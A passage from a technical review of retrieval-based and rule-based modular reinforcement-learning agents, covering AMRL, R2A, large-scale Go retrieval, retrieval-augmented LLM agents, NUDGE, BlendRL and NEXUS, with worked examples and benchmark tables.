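1. Before the agent acts, the module stores a set of cases. Each case contains a state, the action taken there and some measure of the result.
2. It converts each stored state into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar situations have similar lists.
3. When the agent reaches a new state, the module embeds it in the same way and finds the stored states at the smallest distance. These are its nearest neighbours.
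4. The module turns the actions taken in those states into action preferences.

Designers disagree most about the last step, which can be either a fixed formula that a person can work through or a neural network that learns how to interpret the cases.

The simplest method copies the action from the single nearest case. *REGENT* (2024) calls this "Retrieve and Play" and uses it in environments with only a few expert demonstrations. With so little data, a neural network may need a lot of tuning to learn anything, while nearest-neighbour methods tend to do about as well as the data allows.

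Copying a stored action works less well when the past situation only roughly matches the current one. *Dejavu* (2025) tests copying as a baseline for robots and notes that it cannot adjust the action to the new situation. If a robot once moved its gripper ten centimetres to reach a cup that is now twelve centimetres away, the copied movement stops two centimetres short.

Even so, copying can compete with a learned policy. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) compares the two in vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Both methods use the same internal representation of the image, so the comparison isolates what learning a policy adds. The paper also describes an earlier result in which averaging the actions of the nearest neighbours rivalled policies trained to imitate the same demonstrations. In another earlier result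 it describes, a popular type of neural robot policy often produced movements close to ones in its training data. A neural policy may therefore sometimes do something similar to retrieval, but without showing which cases it relies on.

### AMRL's vote among neighbours

AMRL's retrieval module also uses a fixed formula, but it consults several neighbours. Each neighbour $i$ votes for its own action $a_i$, and the strength of the vote is its reward $r_i$ divided by its distance $d_i$ from the current state. The module adds up the votes for each action and applies softmax:

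$$v(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \frac{r_i}{d_i}, \qquad \pi_{\text{ret}}(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)}}$$

When Wolf and Musolesi measured AMRL's speed, the module searched 3,040 recorded steps for four neighbours. In their main experiments, the records came from an agent trained to cross a 5×5 version of the Empty room. The selector weighs the module's result against the other modules' preferences.

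Suppose the module finds these four neighbours, with invented numbers:

| Neighbour's action | Reward | Distance | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Forward | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Left | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The totals are 1.2 for forward, 0.3 for left and 0 for right. If these were the only actions, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. But MiniGrid has seven actions, and softmax gives each a nonzero probability, including those that no neighbour took. Forward therefore drops to about 0.34 and left to 0.14, and each of the other five actions gets 0.10.

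The nearest case has no effect on this result because its reward is zero. Turning right gets the same probability as it would if no neighbour had turned right. A failure therefore does not lower an action's probability, however close the failed case is to the current state. In LavaCrossing, for example, touching lava earns 0 rather than a negative reward, so a record of an agent stepping into lava would not make the next agent less likely to do the same.

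With this formula, modules can again differ in scale, a problem AMRL otherwise avoids by having them output probabilities. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the probability of moving forward would rise from 0.59 to over 0.999. If every distance were twice as large, it would fall to 0.46. How decisive the module is therefore depends on the units of reward and distance, which are unrelated to the quality of its cases.

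It also matters whether $r_i$ is the reward for a single step or the return from that step onwards. Wolf and Musolesi describe each case as a state, an action and a reward, and do not mention returns. If $r_i$ is the single-step reward, the module would have very little information to use in MiniGrid, which gives a reward only for success. In the three tasks used here, the agent succeeds by stepping onto the goal square, so only "move forward" can earn a reward, and the left turn with a reward of 0.6 in the example could not occur. In the middle of a room, all four neighbours would usually have a reward of zero, so the module would give every action the same probability.

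If the database stores returns instead, every step of a successful walk gets a vote, including the turns. But the only reward comes at the end, so without discounting, all the steps of a walk have the same return. A wrong turn that the agent later corrected would count as much as the steps that took it to the goal. This is a smaller problem if the records come from a well-trained agent that makes few wrong turns.

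### An agent that learns what to retrieve

Goyal and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a network that learns both which cases to retrieve and how to use them. Their retrieval-augmented agent, R2A, combines an ordinary agent that learns Q-values with a second network, the retrieval process, which has its own memory of several slots. Each slot holds a list of numbers and can be used to search for different information.

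The agent does not search its whole database, which can contain hundreds of thousands of trajectories. It draws a random batch, which in the Atari experiments contained 256 trajectories of up to 80 steps. For every moment in these trajectories, one network summarizes what happened before and another summarizes what happened afterwards. At each step of play, R2A then does the following:

1. Each slot combines its contents with the agent's current state and produces a query $q$.
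2. The slot compares its query with a key $\kappa$ for every moment in the batch. The keys come from the summaries of what happened before.
3. The slot keeps the ten trajectories that match best overall, and then the ten best-matching moments within them.
4. It retrieves a weighted average of the summaries of what happened after those moments.
5. The slots exchange information, and the agent adds a weighted combination of their contents to its own state before calculating its Q-values.

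In other words, the agent looks for moments with a relevant past and retrieves information about what came next. The matching in the second step is the same kind of attention that EMMA uses to connect objects with sentences. If $v_{ij}$ is the value computed from what happened after moment $j$ of trajectory $i$, the slot retrieves

$$g = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(q \cdot \kappa_{ij} / \sqrt{d}\big)$$

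where $d$ is the length of the lists. Every part of this calculation except the choice of the top ten is smooth, so the training signal from the agent's Q-values can also improve the queries, keys and summaries. Goyal and colleagues give the summaries further training by having them predict the actions, rewards and values in the stored trajectories.

Retrieved information can also mislead the agent, so R2A charges for using it. This device, called an information bottleneck, replaces $g$ with a noisy version $z$, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution $p(z \mid g)$. A second distribution, $r(z \mid m)$, is the network's guess at $z$ from its memory $m$ alone. Training adds a penalty for the difference between them:

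$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid g)\,\|\,r(z \mid m)\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. If $z$ is a single number, both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by $\delta$, it equals $\delta^2/2$. Shifting the mean by 0.1 then adds a penalty of 0.005, while shifting it by 2 adds a penalty of 2. The network therefore learns to let retrieval make large changes only where they improve the agent enough to outweigh the penalty.

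Goyal and colleagues added retrieval to R2D2, a strong agent that learns Q-values and has a recurrent memory, and tested it on Atari games. The agent retrieved only from its own recent experience. Over two billion steps of play, its average score relative to human players was about 11 per cent higher than plain R2D2's. The largest gain was in Frostbite, a game that requires planning well ahead.

Goyal and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered, using the ten games in which retrieval had helped most. When the retrieval process kept its extra computation but could not access the records, the gain disappeared, so the improvement did not come simply from a larger network. The agent also did no better than plain R2D2 when it produced queries directly from its own state, without the separate memory. Shortening the usable part of each trajectory from 80 steps to 5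 made the results worse. Because the tests covered only games with large gains, they explain why retrieval helped in those games but don't measure how much it helps in general.

Goyal and colleagues consider the test without a separate memory similar to neural episodic control, an earlier method that estimates values directly from the nearest stored states. But the test changed only how the agent chose its queries. The network still learned how to use what it retrieved, so the result is not evidence against fixed formulas such as AMRL's.

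The other experiments trained one agent on several tasks from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In a grid world with simulated robot tasks, such as putting one object on another, retrieval made no difference with 10 tasks but a large difference with 20 and 30. This is probably because a network of fixed size has less capacity for each task as the number of tasks grows, whereas the database can hold the details.

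In BabyAI, a grid world with several rooms, the team trained agents on 40 tasks and varied what the database contained. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, with standard errors of 3 to 6 points.

| Agent | 50,000 trajectories per task | 200,000 trajectories per task |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 32 | 45 |
| Retrieval from the current task only | 48 | 64 |
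| Retrieval from all tasks, no bottleneck | 47 | 59 |
| Retrieval from all tasks | 55 | 74 |

Records from other tasks helped only when the agent had the information bottleneck. Some BabyAI tasks combine others, such as going to a door and fetching a key. In these combined tasks, the agent took information from other tasks 54 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent in the remaining tasks. It seems to have found useful sub-tasks in the records without anyone labelling them. In five simulated object-handling tasks with continuous actions, retrieval from all tasks raised the success rate of an imitation-trained policy from 61 to 82 per cent.

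### Fifty million Go positions

R2A searches only a small random batch at a time, which Goyal and colleagues list as a limitation. The agent in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning* (Humphreys, Guez and colleagues, 2022) searches about 50 million positions from Go games on a 9×9 board. The positions came from 3.5 million games that a strong program played against itself. The team stored each position with the next ten moves, the final board and the result of the game.

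There are around $10^{38}$ possible games on a board of this size, so the agent will rarely find an exact match after the opening. Comparing boards stone by stone would not help much either, because one extra stone can change who is winning and boards that look different can share an important pattern.

Humphreys and colleagues therefore used a learned measure of similarity. They first trained a network to predict moves and results without retrieval, then took the values from one of its middle layers and compressed them to 512 numbers. They then froze this embedding. Unlike R2A's attention over a small batch, a fast search through 50 million entries has no useful derivative, so the agent's training could not improve the embedding directly. Freezing it also meant the team had to embed the database only once.

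The agent retrieves up to ten neighbours and gives them to a second network as extra input. This network processes each neighbour alongside the current position, adds up the results and predicts good moves and the likely winner. The agent then chooses a move with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible sequences of moves using the network's predictions. The search ran 200 simulations per move in the main tests.

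Humphreys and colleagues use a network instead of a formula because the neighbours are almost always imperfect matches. They argue that the agent has to ignore some aspects of a retrieved game and emphasize others, depending on the position. For example, a stored game may contain a useful sequence in one corner even though its result was decided by a fight in another corner that doesn't exist on the current board. AMRL's formula would use the action and the result together, with no way to separate them. In a small empty room, where many stored states are nearly identical to the current one, there is much less to interpret, so the argument for a network is weaker.

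A network that learns to interpret neighbours can also learn to rely on them too much. If the agent could retrieve the game it was training on, the stored moves would contain the answer. The team therefore split the database in half and always retrieved neighbours from the half that did not contain the current game. They also randomly removed some neighbours during training and replaced others with the neighbours of an unrelated position. The replacements mattered most, because without them an agent that played directly from the network's predictions, with no search, did significantly worse than one that didn't use retrieval.

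With these precautions, retrieval improved predictions throughout the game for networks of every size tested. The agent also won more games with retrieval against Pachi, a Go program that plays above strong amateur level on this board, though the gain was much smaller when the agent played without tree search. When only 1 per cent of the positions in the database were available, the network's predictions were worse than those of a network without retrieval.

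Positions from games against Pachi were less similar to the stored positions than the test positions had been. The researchers added about 600,000 positions from earlier games between their agents and Pachi, which enlarged the database by little more than 1 per cent. The agent then won more often, although none of its parameters had changed. Using the new positions alone gave a smaller benefit than adding them to the original database.

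AMRL gets the same advantage from an editable list of rules. The test was favourable, however, because the new games were against the opponent that the agent was about to face again. Pachi chose the first six moves to vary the openings, but some of the gain may have come from positions that closely repeated earlier games.

### Language models that retrieve experience

A language model can read retrieved past cases as text, so designers don't need to build a special network to interpret them. Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested this in two text-based environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. ScienceWorld's tasks are based on an elementary-school science curriculum.

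Their system stores whole trajectories, mostly demonstrations by scripted experts, with an embedding for each. It finds the trajectories closest to the new task and adds them to the model's prompt. The researchers split the task types into an easy group for training and a hard group that they held back. They used four small open models with four to eight billion parameters.

They first tested retrieval without training the models. With four trajectories in the prompt, the success rate of Ministral 3-8B rose from 4 to 64 per cent in ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, its best result was 35 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without retrieval. On hard ALFWorld tasks, the model succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the database covered all types of task, but 7 per cent when it covered only the easy ones.

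Refreshing the retrieved trajectories at every step, instead of choosing them once at the start, often helped when the database suited the task. But on hard ALFWorld tasks with the full database, it lowered the success rate from 65 to 56 per cent. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the agent behaves less coherently because its earlier actions stay in the prompt after the examples that led to them are replaced.

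The researchers then trained the models to imitate expert demonstrations of the easy tasks, without using rewards. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of additional parameters. They trained one version of each model without retrieved trajectories and another with two in its prompt throughout training. The table gives success rates on hard tasks, in per cent.

| Model and environment | Retrieval, no training | Training, no retrieval | Retrieval added after training | Retrieval during and after training |
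|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B, ALFWorld | 48 | 34 | 67 | 89 |
| Gemma 3-4B, ALFWorld | 5 | 2 | 3 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 71 | 21 | 71 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, ALFWorld | 54 | 23 | 69 | 92 |
| Ministral 3-8B, ScienceWorld | 19 | 16 | 28 | 42 |
| Gemma 3-4B, ScienceWorld | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 6 | 8 | 23 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, ScienceWorld | 16 | 14 | 13 | 30 |

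Models trained with retrieved cases used them far better than models trained without retrieval in ALFWorld, and the same was true for three of the four models in ScienceWorld. This supports Humphreys and colleagues' view that an agent should learn how to interpret its cases. It also fits a simpler explanation, that models trained without retrieval learned to do the easy tasks from memory and attend less to the prompt.

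The models had not been trained on the hard tasks, but the database contained expert demonstrations of the same types of task. For example, an agent trained to clean objects might have to heat one, and could read how an expert had done so. These results therefore measure how well an agent follows relevant examples, not whether it can complete the tasks without them.

Retrieval could help even when the cases were few or unsuccessful. Ministral kept most of its gains when the database had only five expert trajectories for each type of hard task. In another test, the database contained only the agent's own first attempt at the task it was about to repeat. All 61 first attempts in ALFWorld had failed, yet the model trained with retrieval did substantially better on its second attempt when it could read the first. AMRL's formula would have ignored these cases because they earned no reward, but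 a language model can identify what went wrong and try something else. In ScienceWorld, however, the agent did worse when it reread its own attempts.

*ExpWeaver* (2026) points out that copying whole trajectories into the prompt takes up a lot of space, and that the most similar experience isn't necessarily the most useful. It instead stores a summary of each experience as a list of numbers. The model retrieves the best-matching lists and mixes them into its internal state as it writes each word. This saves space in the prompt, but people can't read what the model retrieves.

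*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, warns that agents tend to follow successful trajectories closely, so even a small change in the situation can lead to errors. Many designers therefore have a model extract general lessons from several similar trajectories. These lessons can be stored as text that people can read and edit, much like rules written by a person.

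### What a retrieved case explains

People can see which cases a retrieval agent consulted, which let Goyal and colleagues measure how often R2A drew on other tasks in BabyAI. But a list of cases fully explains an action only if people also know why the agent chose those cases and how it used them. When the agent uses a fixed formula, as AMRL does, a person can recalculate the votes to see how it used the cases.

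The choice of cases is harder to explain when a network has learned the measure of similarity. Humphreys and colleagues looked at some of the positions their agent retrieved and found sensible matches in both small patterns and the overall shape of the board. This is reassuring, but the embedding may have matched those positions for reasons a person looking at the boards would not notice. R2A's choices are even harder to review because one decision in an Atari game can draw on up to 80 trajectories, ten for each of eight slots.

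How the agent has learned to use the retrieved cases is also hidden. R2A averages summaries of what happened next, adds noise and mixes the results across slots, so a person who watches the retrieved trajectories can't tell what the agent took from them. In Go, Humphreys and colleagues replaced the retrieved positions with random ones. With tree search, the agent played worse but still better than one that had never used retrieval, so some of the benefit of training with retrieval was evidently stored in its parameters. The cases retrieved for a given move may therefore explain only part of the agent's advantage.

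Language models keep the cases readable, which makes it easier to change them and observe the effect. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) keeps the selected trajectory the same and varies only the form in which the agent receives it, which separates the effect of presentation from the effect of case selection. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered the agents' memories. Distorting the original trajectories significantly reduced performance, so the agents were using them. Distorting the condensed lessons often made little or no difference, and in one system even removing them had only a marginal effect. In another system, which gave the agent lessons but no original trajectories, changing the lessons' meaning still had only a mild effect. The lessons are shorter and easier to read than the trajectories, but they could mislead someone trying to understand these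 agents, because they may have hardly influenced what the agents did.

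## Readable rules that choose between trained skills

A readable lesson explains little about an agent's behaviour if the agent can ignore it. In AMRL, a person can read every rule in the rule module, but a neural network sets how much influence that module has in each state. Suppose an agent steering a submarine runs out of air because it kept shooting at sharks. The mistake was in the choice of what to do next, and a person can't read the reason for it in a neural selector's weights. Some designers therefore use readable rules to choose what the agent does. If the list of rules is short, a person can find the rule that caused the mistake and change it.

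### Logical rules for single actions

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, built an agent called NUDGE whose whole policy is a set of weighted logical rules. In one of their test games, GetOut, the agent has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding an enemy. These are three of the rules after training, with their weights:

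- If an enemy is close, jump (0.57).
- If the agent has no key and the key is to its left, go left (0.32).
- If the agent has the key and the door is to its right, go right (0.56).

Conditions such as "close" are true to a degree between 0 and 1, as in KoGuN. NUDGE scores a rule by multiplying its weight by the degrees of all its conditions. If an enemy is close with degree 0.4, jumping scores about 0.23. If the agent has the key and the door is to its right with degree 0.9, going right scores about 0.51. Softmax turns these scores into action probabilities.

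Finding good rules is harder than applying them, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. NUDGE therefore needs a neural policy that has already learned the game. It starts with a general rule, such as "jump if there is an enemy", adds one condition at a time and keeps the versions that agree best with the neural policy. Reinforcement learning then sets the rules' weights.

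The rules are easy to adapt. In another test game, a fish eats smaller fish and dodges bigger ones. In a variant, it has to eat green fish and dodge red ones. With the condition "is bigger" replaced by "has the same colour", the agent scored 3.26 on average without retraining, compared with −0.37 for a neural PPO agent, which has no such condition to replace.

However, a readable rule may still make little sense. Two of the published rules for the fish game have the same conditions: another fish is bigger than the agent and to its left. One rule, labeled "to eat", recommends going up, and the other, labeled "to dodge", recommends going down.

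Rules for single actions also multiply quickly. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that brings divers to the surface, can shoot sharks and enemy submarines, and must surface before its oxygen runs out. NUDGE needs many rules for what a person would think of as one task, fighting the enemies. It needs separate rules for firing left and firing right at an enemy at the same depth, and more for turning round, moving up or down to aim, and dodging enemies and missiles.

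*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a NUDGE policy for Seaquest with 16 such rules. It also reproduces another team's decision tree for Pong, which has a precise test whose purpose is hard to see: whether the paddle's height minus the ball's horizontal position is at most −1.20.

Detailed rules did not make NUDGE good at Seaquest either. In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) report that NUDGE scored 64 points, while random play scored 216 and a human reference player scored 4,425. Their agent, BlendRL, scored 4,204 by mixing a logical policy with a neural policy that takes the screen as input.

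BlendRL's selector consists of rules such as "if an enemy is close, use the neural policy". Training gives each rule a weight, so their wording alone can mislead. The rule that favours the neural policy near an enemy got a weight of 0.98, while the rule that favours the logical policy when oxygen is low got 0.02. A person can see these weights, but when the neural policy has control, nobody can tell whether the agent is trying to shoot a shark, reach a diver or do something else.

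### NEXUS: rules for choosing skills

Emunds and colleagues' own agent, NEXUS, uses rules to choose a skill and leaves the steering to neural networks. Its skills for Seaquest are "fight enemies", "rescue divers" and "surface". The designers build an agent as follows:

1. They describe each state as a list of objects with their positions and other properties, such as the oxygen level.
2. They give a language model the game's manual and the format of this list. The model proposes three or four skills and writes a reward function for each.
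3. The model then writes a meta-policy, a short program that chooses a skill in each state.
4. People check and correct the rewards and the program.
5. The agent plays the game and trains all its skills at the same time.

The meta-policy chooses a skill at every step, whereas many hierarchical agents let a skill run until it finishes. It uses hard selection, but fixed rules or learned Q-values choose the skill, which avoids the random draw that hampered learning in AMRL.

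Each skill has its own Q-network and learns even when another skill is in control. For example, if the fighting skill happens to steer the submarine into a diver, the rescue skill receives its own reward for that step and learns from it. This works because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one way of acting from experience that another produced. The network for skill $n$ learns to predict

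$$R_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{n,t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_a Q_n(s_{t+1}, a)\right]$$

where $r_{n,t}$ is the skill's own reward. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the prediction relies on the rewards that actually followed, as opposed to the network's estimate of what the skill could achieve from the next state. Emunds and colleagues set it to 0.5 or 0.65 for the Atari skills.

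Both parts of this target are slightly wrong for an agent with several skills. Another skill's actions may have produced the rewards that followed, and the maximum is calculated as if this skill will keep control. Earlier modular agents had the second problem too, which is called the illusion of control. These errors do limited harm because NEXUS never compares one skill's Q-values with another's. When it uses values to choose a skill, it takes them from a separate network trained on the game's own reward.

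Separate rewards keep the skills distinct. When hierarchical agents discover skills by themselves, the skills often overlap, or the agent relies mostly on one. Training a separate network for each skill also helps. Emunds and colleagues trained a single network on the same skill rewards, using the same rules to decide which reward counted at each step. It learned some of the skills but could not coordinate them, and did much worse than NEXUS.

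### One decision under three meta-policies

Emunds and colleagues compared three kinds of meta-policy. The neural version predicts the future game reward for each skill and picks the skill with the highest value. The purely rule-based version for Seaquest goes through these rules in order:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
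4. Otherwise, fight.

"Low" means an oxygen level below 10, and "close" means less than 40 pixels away.

The filtered version uses rules to exclude skills and a learned value to choose among the rest. Fighting is always allowed. Rescuing is allowed if a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. This is a form of masking, applied to skills instead of actions.

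Suppose the submarine has two divers on board, another diver is in sight and a shark is 30 pixels away. The table shows what each version would do at two oxygen levels, using made-up numbers for the learned values.

| | Oxygen at 50 | Oxygen at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of fighting | 30 | 30 |
| Learned value of rescuing | 40 | 40 |
| Learned value of surfacing | 45 | 35 |
| Neural version | Surface | Rescue |
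| Purely rule-based version | Fight | Surface |
| Filtered version | Rescue | Rescue |

With plenty of oxygen, the filter prevents a needless trip to the surface. The purely rule-based version fights because the shark is within 40 pixels, even if the diver is closer. At an oxygen level of 8, only the purely rule-based version is certain to surface. The filter allows surfacing but doesn't require it, so the submarine can still run out of air if the network undervalues it.

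The trained filtered agent chose to surface in about 70 per cent of the steps in which its rules allowed it, and did something else in the rest. Some of these other choices may have been sensible, such as shooting a shark that blocked the way. Performance fell when Emunds and colleagues replaced the learned values with a random choice among the allowed skills, so the values were useful overall. But when the rules allow several skills, a person reading them can only tell what the agent might do. Emunds and colleagues recommend the purely rule-based version where interpretability matters most, and the filtered version where several skills often make sense at once.

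### Game scores and the manual's goals

A high score doesn't always mean that an agent is playing the game as intended. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey on the top platform, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. The PPO agents in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) averaged 14,592 points without ever reaching the second floor. Emunds and colleagues therefore measured both the score and progress towards the goal stated in the manual, counting divers in Seaquest and platforms reached in Kangaroo.

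They trained each agent on 200 million frames per Atari game and averaged the NEXUS results over six random seeds. They then tested the agents, without retraining, on simplified games with the enemies and other threats removed. PQN is the Q-learning method on which they built NEXUS. These are the Seaquest results:

| Agent | Score | Divers collected | Score, no threats | Divers, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
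| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, purely rule-based | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 |
| NEXUS, filtered | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 |

All three versions of NEXUS scored about the same in the normal game, well above PPO and PQN. The neural version has the same skills and separate rewards as the other two, so these seem to account for most of the gain in score. The rules made more difference when the threats were removed. With no enemy nearby, the purely rule-based agent collects divers and surfaces when it has them all. The neural meta-policy was never trained on a sea without enemies, and its agent scored zero.

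The neural agent still collected 6.7 divers on average in the empty sea, so the measure apparently counts divers whom the agent picks up but never delivers. BlendRL's averages are high, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the mean in the simplified game.

In Kangaroo, the progress figures are percentages of the level completed. Those above 100 presumably include progress after the first rescue.

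| Agent | Score | Level completed | Score, no threats | Level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 33.3 | 150 | 33.3 |
| PQN | 950 | 47.3 | 339 | 40.5 |
| NEXUS, neural | 1,889 | 70.6 | 551 | 58.9 |
| NEXUS, purely rule-based | 1,030 | 83.8 | 449 | 52.0 |
| NEXUS, filtered | 909 | 85.6 | 675 | 72.1 |
| NUDGE | 1,522 | 110.0 | 1,967 | 101.7 |
| BlendRL | 1,956 | 101.7 | 1,944 | 118.3 |

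The two NEXUS versions with rules got further than the neural version, although they scored fewer points. But NUDGE and BlendRL got further still, so applying rules to skills instead of single actions did not help with the manual's goal in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the success of NUDGE and BlendRL to detailed hand-coded knowledge, which takes much more work to write than rules about skills. The game may also suit rules for single actions, since Shindo and colleagues note that it has few enemies and requires fewer quick reactions.

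Without threats, the purely rule-based version fell from 83.8 to 52.0 per cent, the largest drop of any agent in the table, and finished behind the neural version. Its rules give control to the enemy-handling skill if a threat is close, to the fruit-collecting skill if fruit is near, and to the navigation skill otherwise. Removing the threats may have given the fruit skill control in situations where it had rarely had it before. If that skill gets stuck near fruit, no rule takes control away from it. The filtered version can switch to navigation when navigation has the higher learned value, and it fell only to 72.1 per cent.

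The third main test was Crafter, a game of survival, mining and crafting, in which the agents trained for a billion frames. All the NEXUS versions learned the five skills proposed by the language model, while PQN learned only some of them. When the need to drink was removed, every NEXUS version performed as well as before or better. Emunds and colleagues attribute this robustness to the rules, which can switch off skills that are no longer needed. The rules can't fully explain the result in Crafter, because the neural version was also robust.

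### Rules drafted by a language model

Read and Reward used language models to turn a manual into a list of good and bad objects. NEXUS asks for more, because the model must decide which skills the game requires, how to reward them and when to use each one. Emunds and colleagues used GPT-4o in July 2025 and published its unedited answers. Most of the structure was sensible, but some of the code would have trained or steered the agent badly:

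- The Seaquest code calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number visible in the water. With no divers in sight, it would have treated the submarine as full and sent it to the surface.
- The test for whether a threat was near used the same collision checks as the penalty for being hit, so the agent would have started avoiding a shark only after touching it.
- The climbing reward in Kangaroo paid 0.1 for every step upwards and charged nothing for steps downwards. An agent could have earned more by going up and down a ladder than by reaching the top.

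The researchers corrected all three by using the game's own count of divers, dropping the separate avoidance skill and basing the climbing reward on the change in height in either direction. They also set distance and oxygen thresholds in Seaquest. In Crafter, they wrote all the skill rewards by hand and moved fighting ahead of eating and drinking in the rules. They derived the filtered version's rules by hand too. Of the main components the model generated, only the list of Crafter skills needed no change beyond new names.

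One of the corrections made a skill's name less accurate. The final version of "fight enemies" receives a reward of 1 whenever the game score rises and a penalty of 1 when the submarine loses a life. Delivering divers also raises the score, so the skill is also rewarded for that.

BlendRL gives the language model a smaller role. People write instructions in English, such as "If a shark or missile is close by, use the neural agent", and GPT-4o translates them into logical rules. GPT-4o also writes the code that decides whether each condition is true. The code printed in the paper has two errors: the value for "close by" increases with distance, and the value for "all divers collected" is 0.54 when the submarine is empty. If the working code is the same, someone who checked only the rules would miss both errors.

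GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might make fewer mistakes. Emunds and colleagues still expect a person to check the rules and rewards. They suggest automating part of the checking by comparing the code with what happens during play.

NEXUS also needs the objects' positions. In the main experiments, the game supplied exact positions, though Emunds and colleagues also tested noisy detections. A robot would need a vision system to estimate these positions. NEXUS requires discrete actions too, because each skill compares the Q-values of every available action, which is impossible if an action can be any angle or speed. Emunds and colleagues think a training method that learns a policy alongside the Q-values would remove this limit.

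### Other ways to combine rules and skills

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a language model's mistakes during training. The model reads a game manual and describes each skill by what it requires and what it achieves. Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, wood, iron and coal. A planner uses these descriptions to put the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains them one after another. Once a new skill starts to succeed, the language model compares the skill's description with records of the successful attempts and revises it if necessary. In a version of Crafter, the agent found diamonds 88.2 per cent of the time, 1.9 times as often as the best alternative.

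SCALAR also rewards a skill for what later skills achieve. Its iron-collecting skill can therefore learn not to rush towards ore when that would leave the agent badly hurt beside an enemy. NEXUS rewards a skill only for its own task, so nothing trains the skill to leave the agent in a good position for the next one. Rewarding each skill separately keeps its purpose clear but may make the skills work together less well.

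A planner can also revise its plan during play. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner finds a route to the goal on a simplified map and gives a neural controller the first intermediate goal. When the controller returns new information, the planner updates the map and plans again.

Other agents learn their rules from play. *Deduction with Induction* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes HRL-ID, an agent that extracts rules for choosing sub-goals and replaces them when its success rate changes enough. If no rule applies, a learned high-level policy usually chooses the sub-goal. HRL-ID can also generalize its rules for use in another game. For example, it can turn a rule about collecting a key in Montezuma's Revenge into one about collecting any item, then apply it to fruit in Kangaroo.

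*EXPLORER* (Basu, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) also learns rules from play, but its rules choose single actions in text games. The agent may learn that apples go in the fridge, then add an exception after failing with a rotten apple. It also extends its rules to similar objects, such as other fruit. In household games with unfamiliar objects, its best version scored 0.83 out of 1 at the hardest level, compared with 0.30 for a neural agent. At the medium level, the neural agent did better, by 0.73 to 0.64.

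Ye and colleagues, some of whom also worked on NEXUS, instead use rules only at the start of training. In their method, H²RL, a logical manager chooses among pretrained skills while a neural policy learns alongside it. They then discard the manager and the skills and continue training the neural policy alone. They argue that logical reasoning at every step slows an agent down and is difficult to use with continuous actions.

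In Kangaroo, the logical manager alone reached the fourth floor in 30 per cent of runs. Two kinds of Q-learning agent reached it every time after pretraining on experience collected by the manager, but never got past the first floor without that pretraining. The pretraining did not clearly help in Seaquest, and Ye and colleagues think this may be because the manager's rules or the skills were poor. The finished agent is an ordinary neural network, so it no longer has rules that a person can read or edit.

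## Do readable modules speed up learning or raise scores?

H²RL uses its rules only at the start of training, to get a neural network past the stage where it earns no reward. Experiments that test whether readable modules help in this way have to separate two effects. An agent with modules may reach a good score sooner but finish no better than a network trained from scratch, or it may solve tasks that the network doesn't solve within its training time.

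### AMRL, KIAN, KoGuN and PPO on the same tasks

Wolf and Musolesi gave AMRL, KIAN and KoGuN the same three modules and compared them with plain PPO, which had no modules. The modules were the six MiniGrid rules, a skill for the Unlock task and a database of walks across a 5×5 empty room. Each agent trained on each task with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean reward after training, with the standard deviation in brackets.

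| Agent | DoorKey 6×6 | DoorKey 8×8 | LavaCrossing S9N1 | LavaCrossing S9N2 | Empty 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRL, soft selection | 0.93 (0.005) | 0.94 (0.005) | 0.90 (0.009) | 0.54 (0.41) | 0.93 (0.009) |
| AMRL, hard selection | 0.84 (0.29) | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.93 (0.01) |
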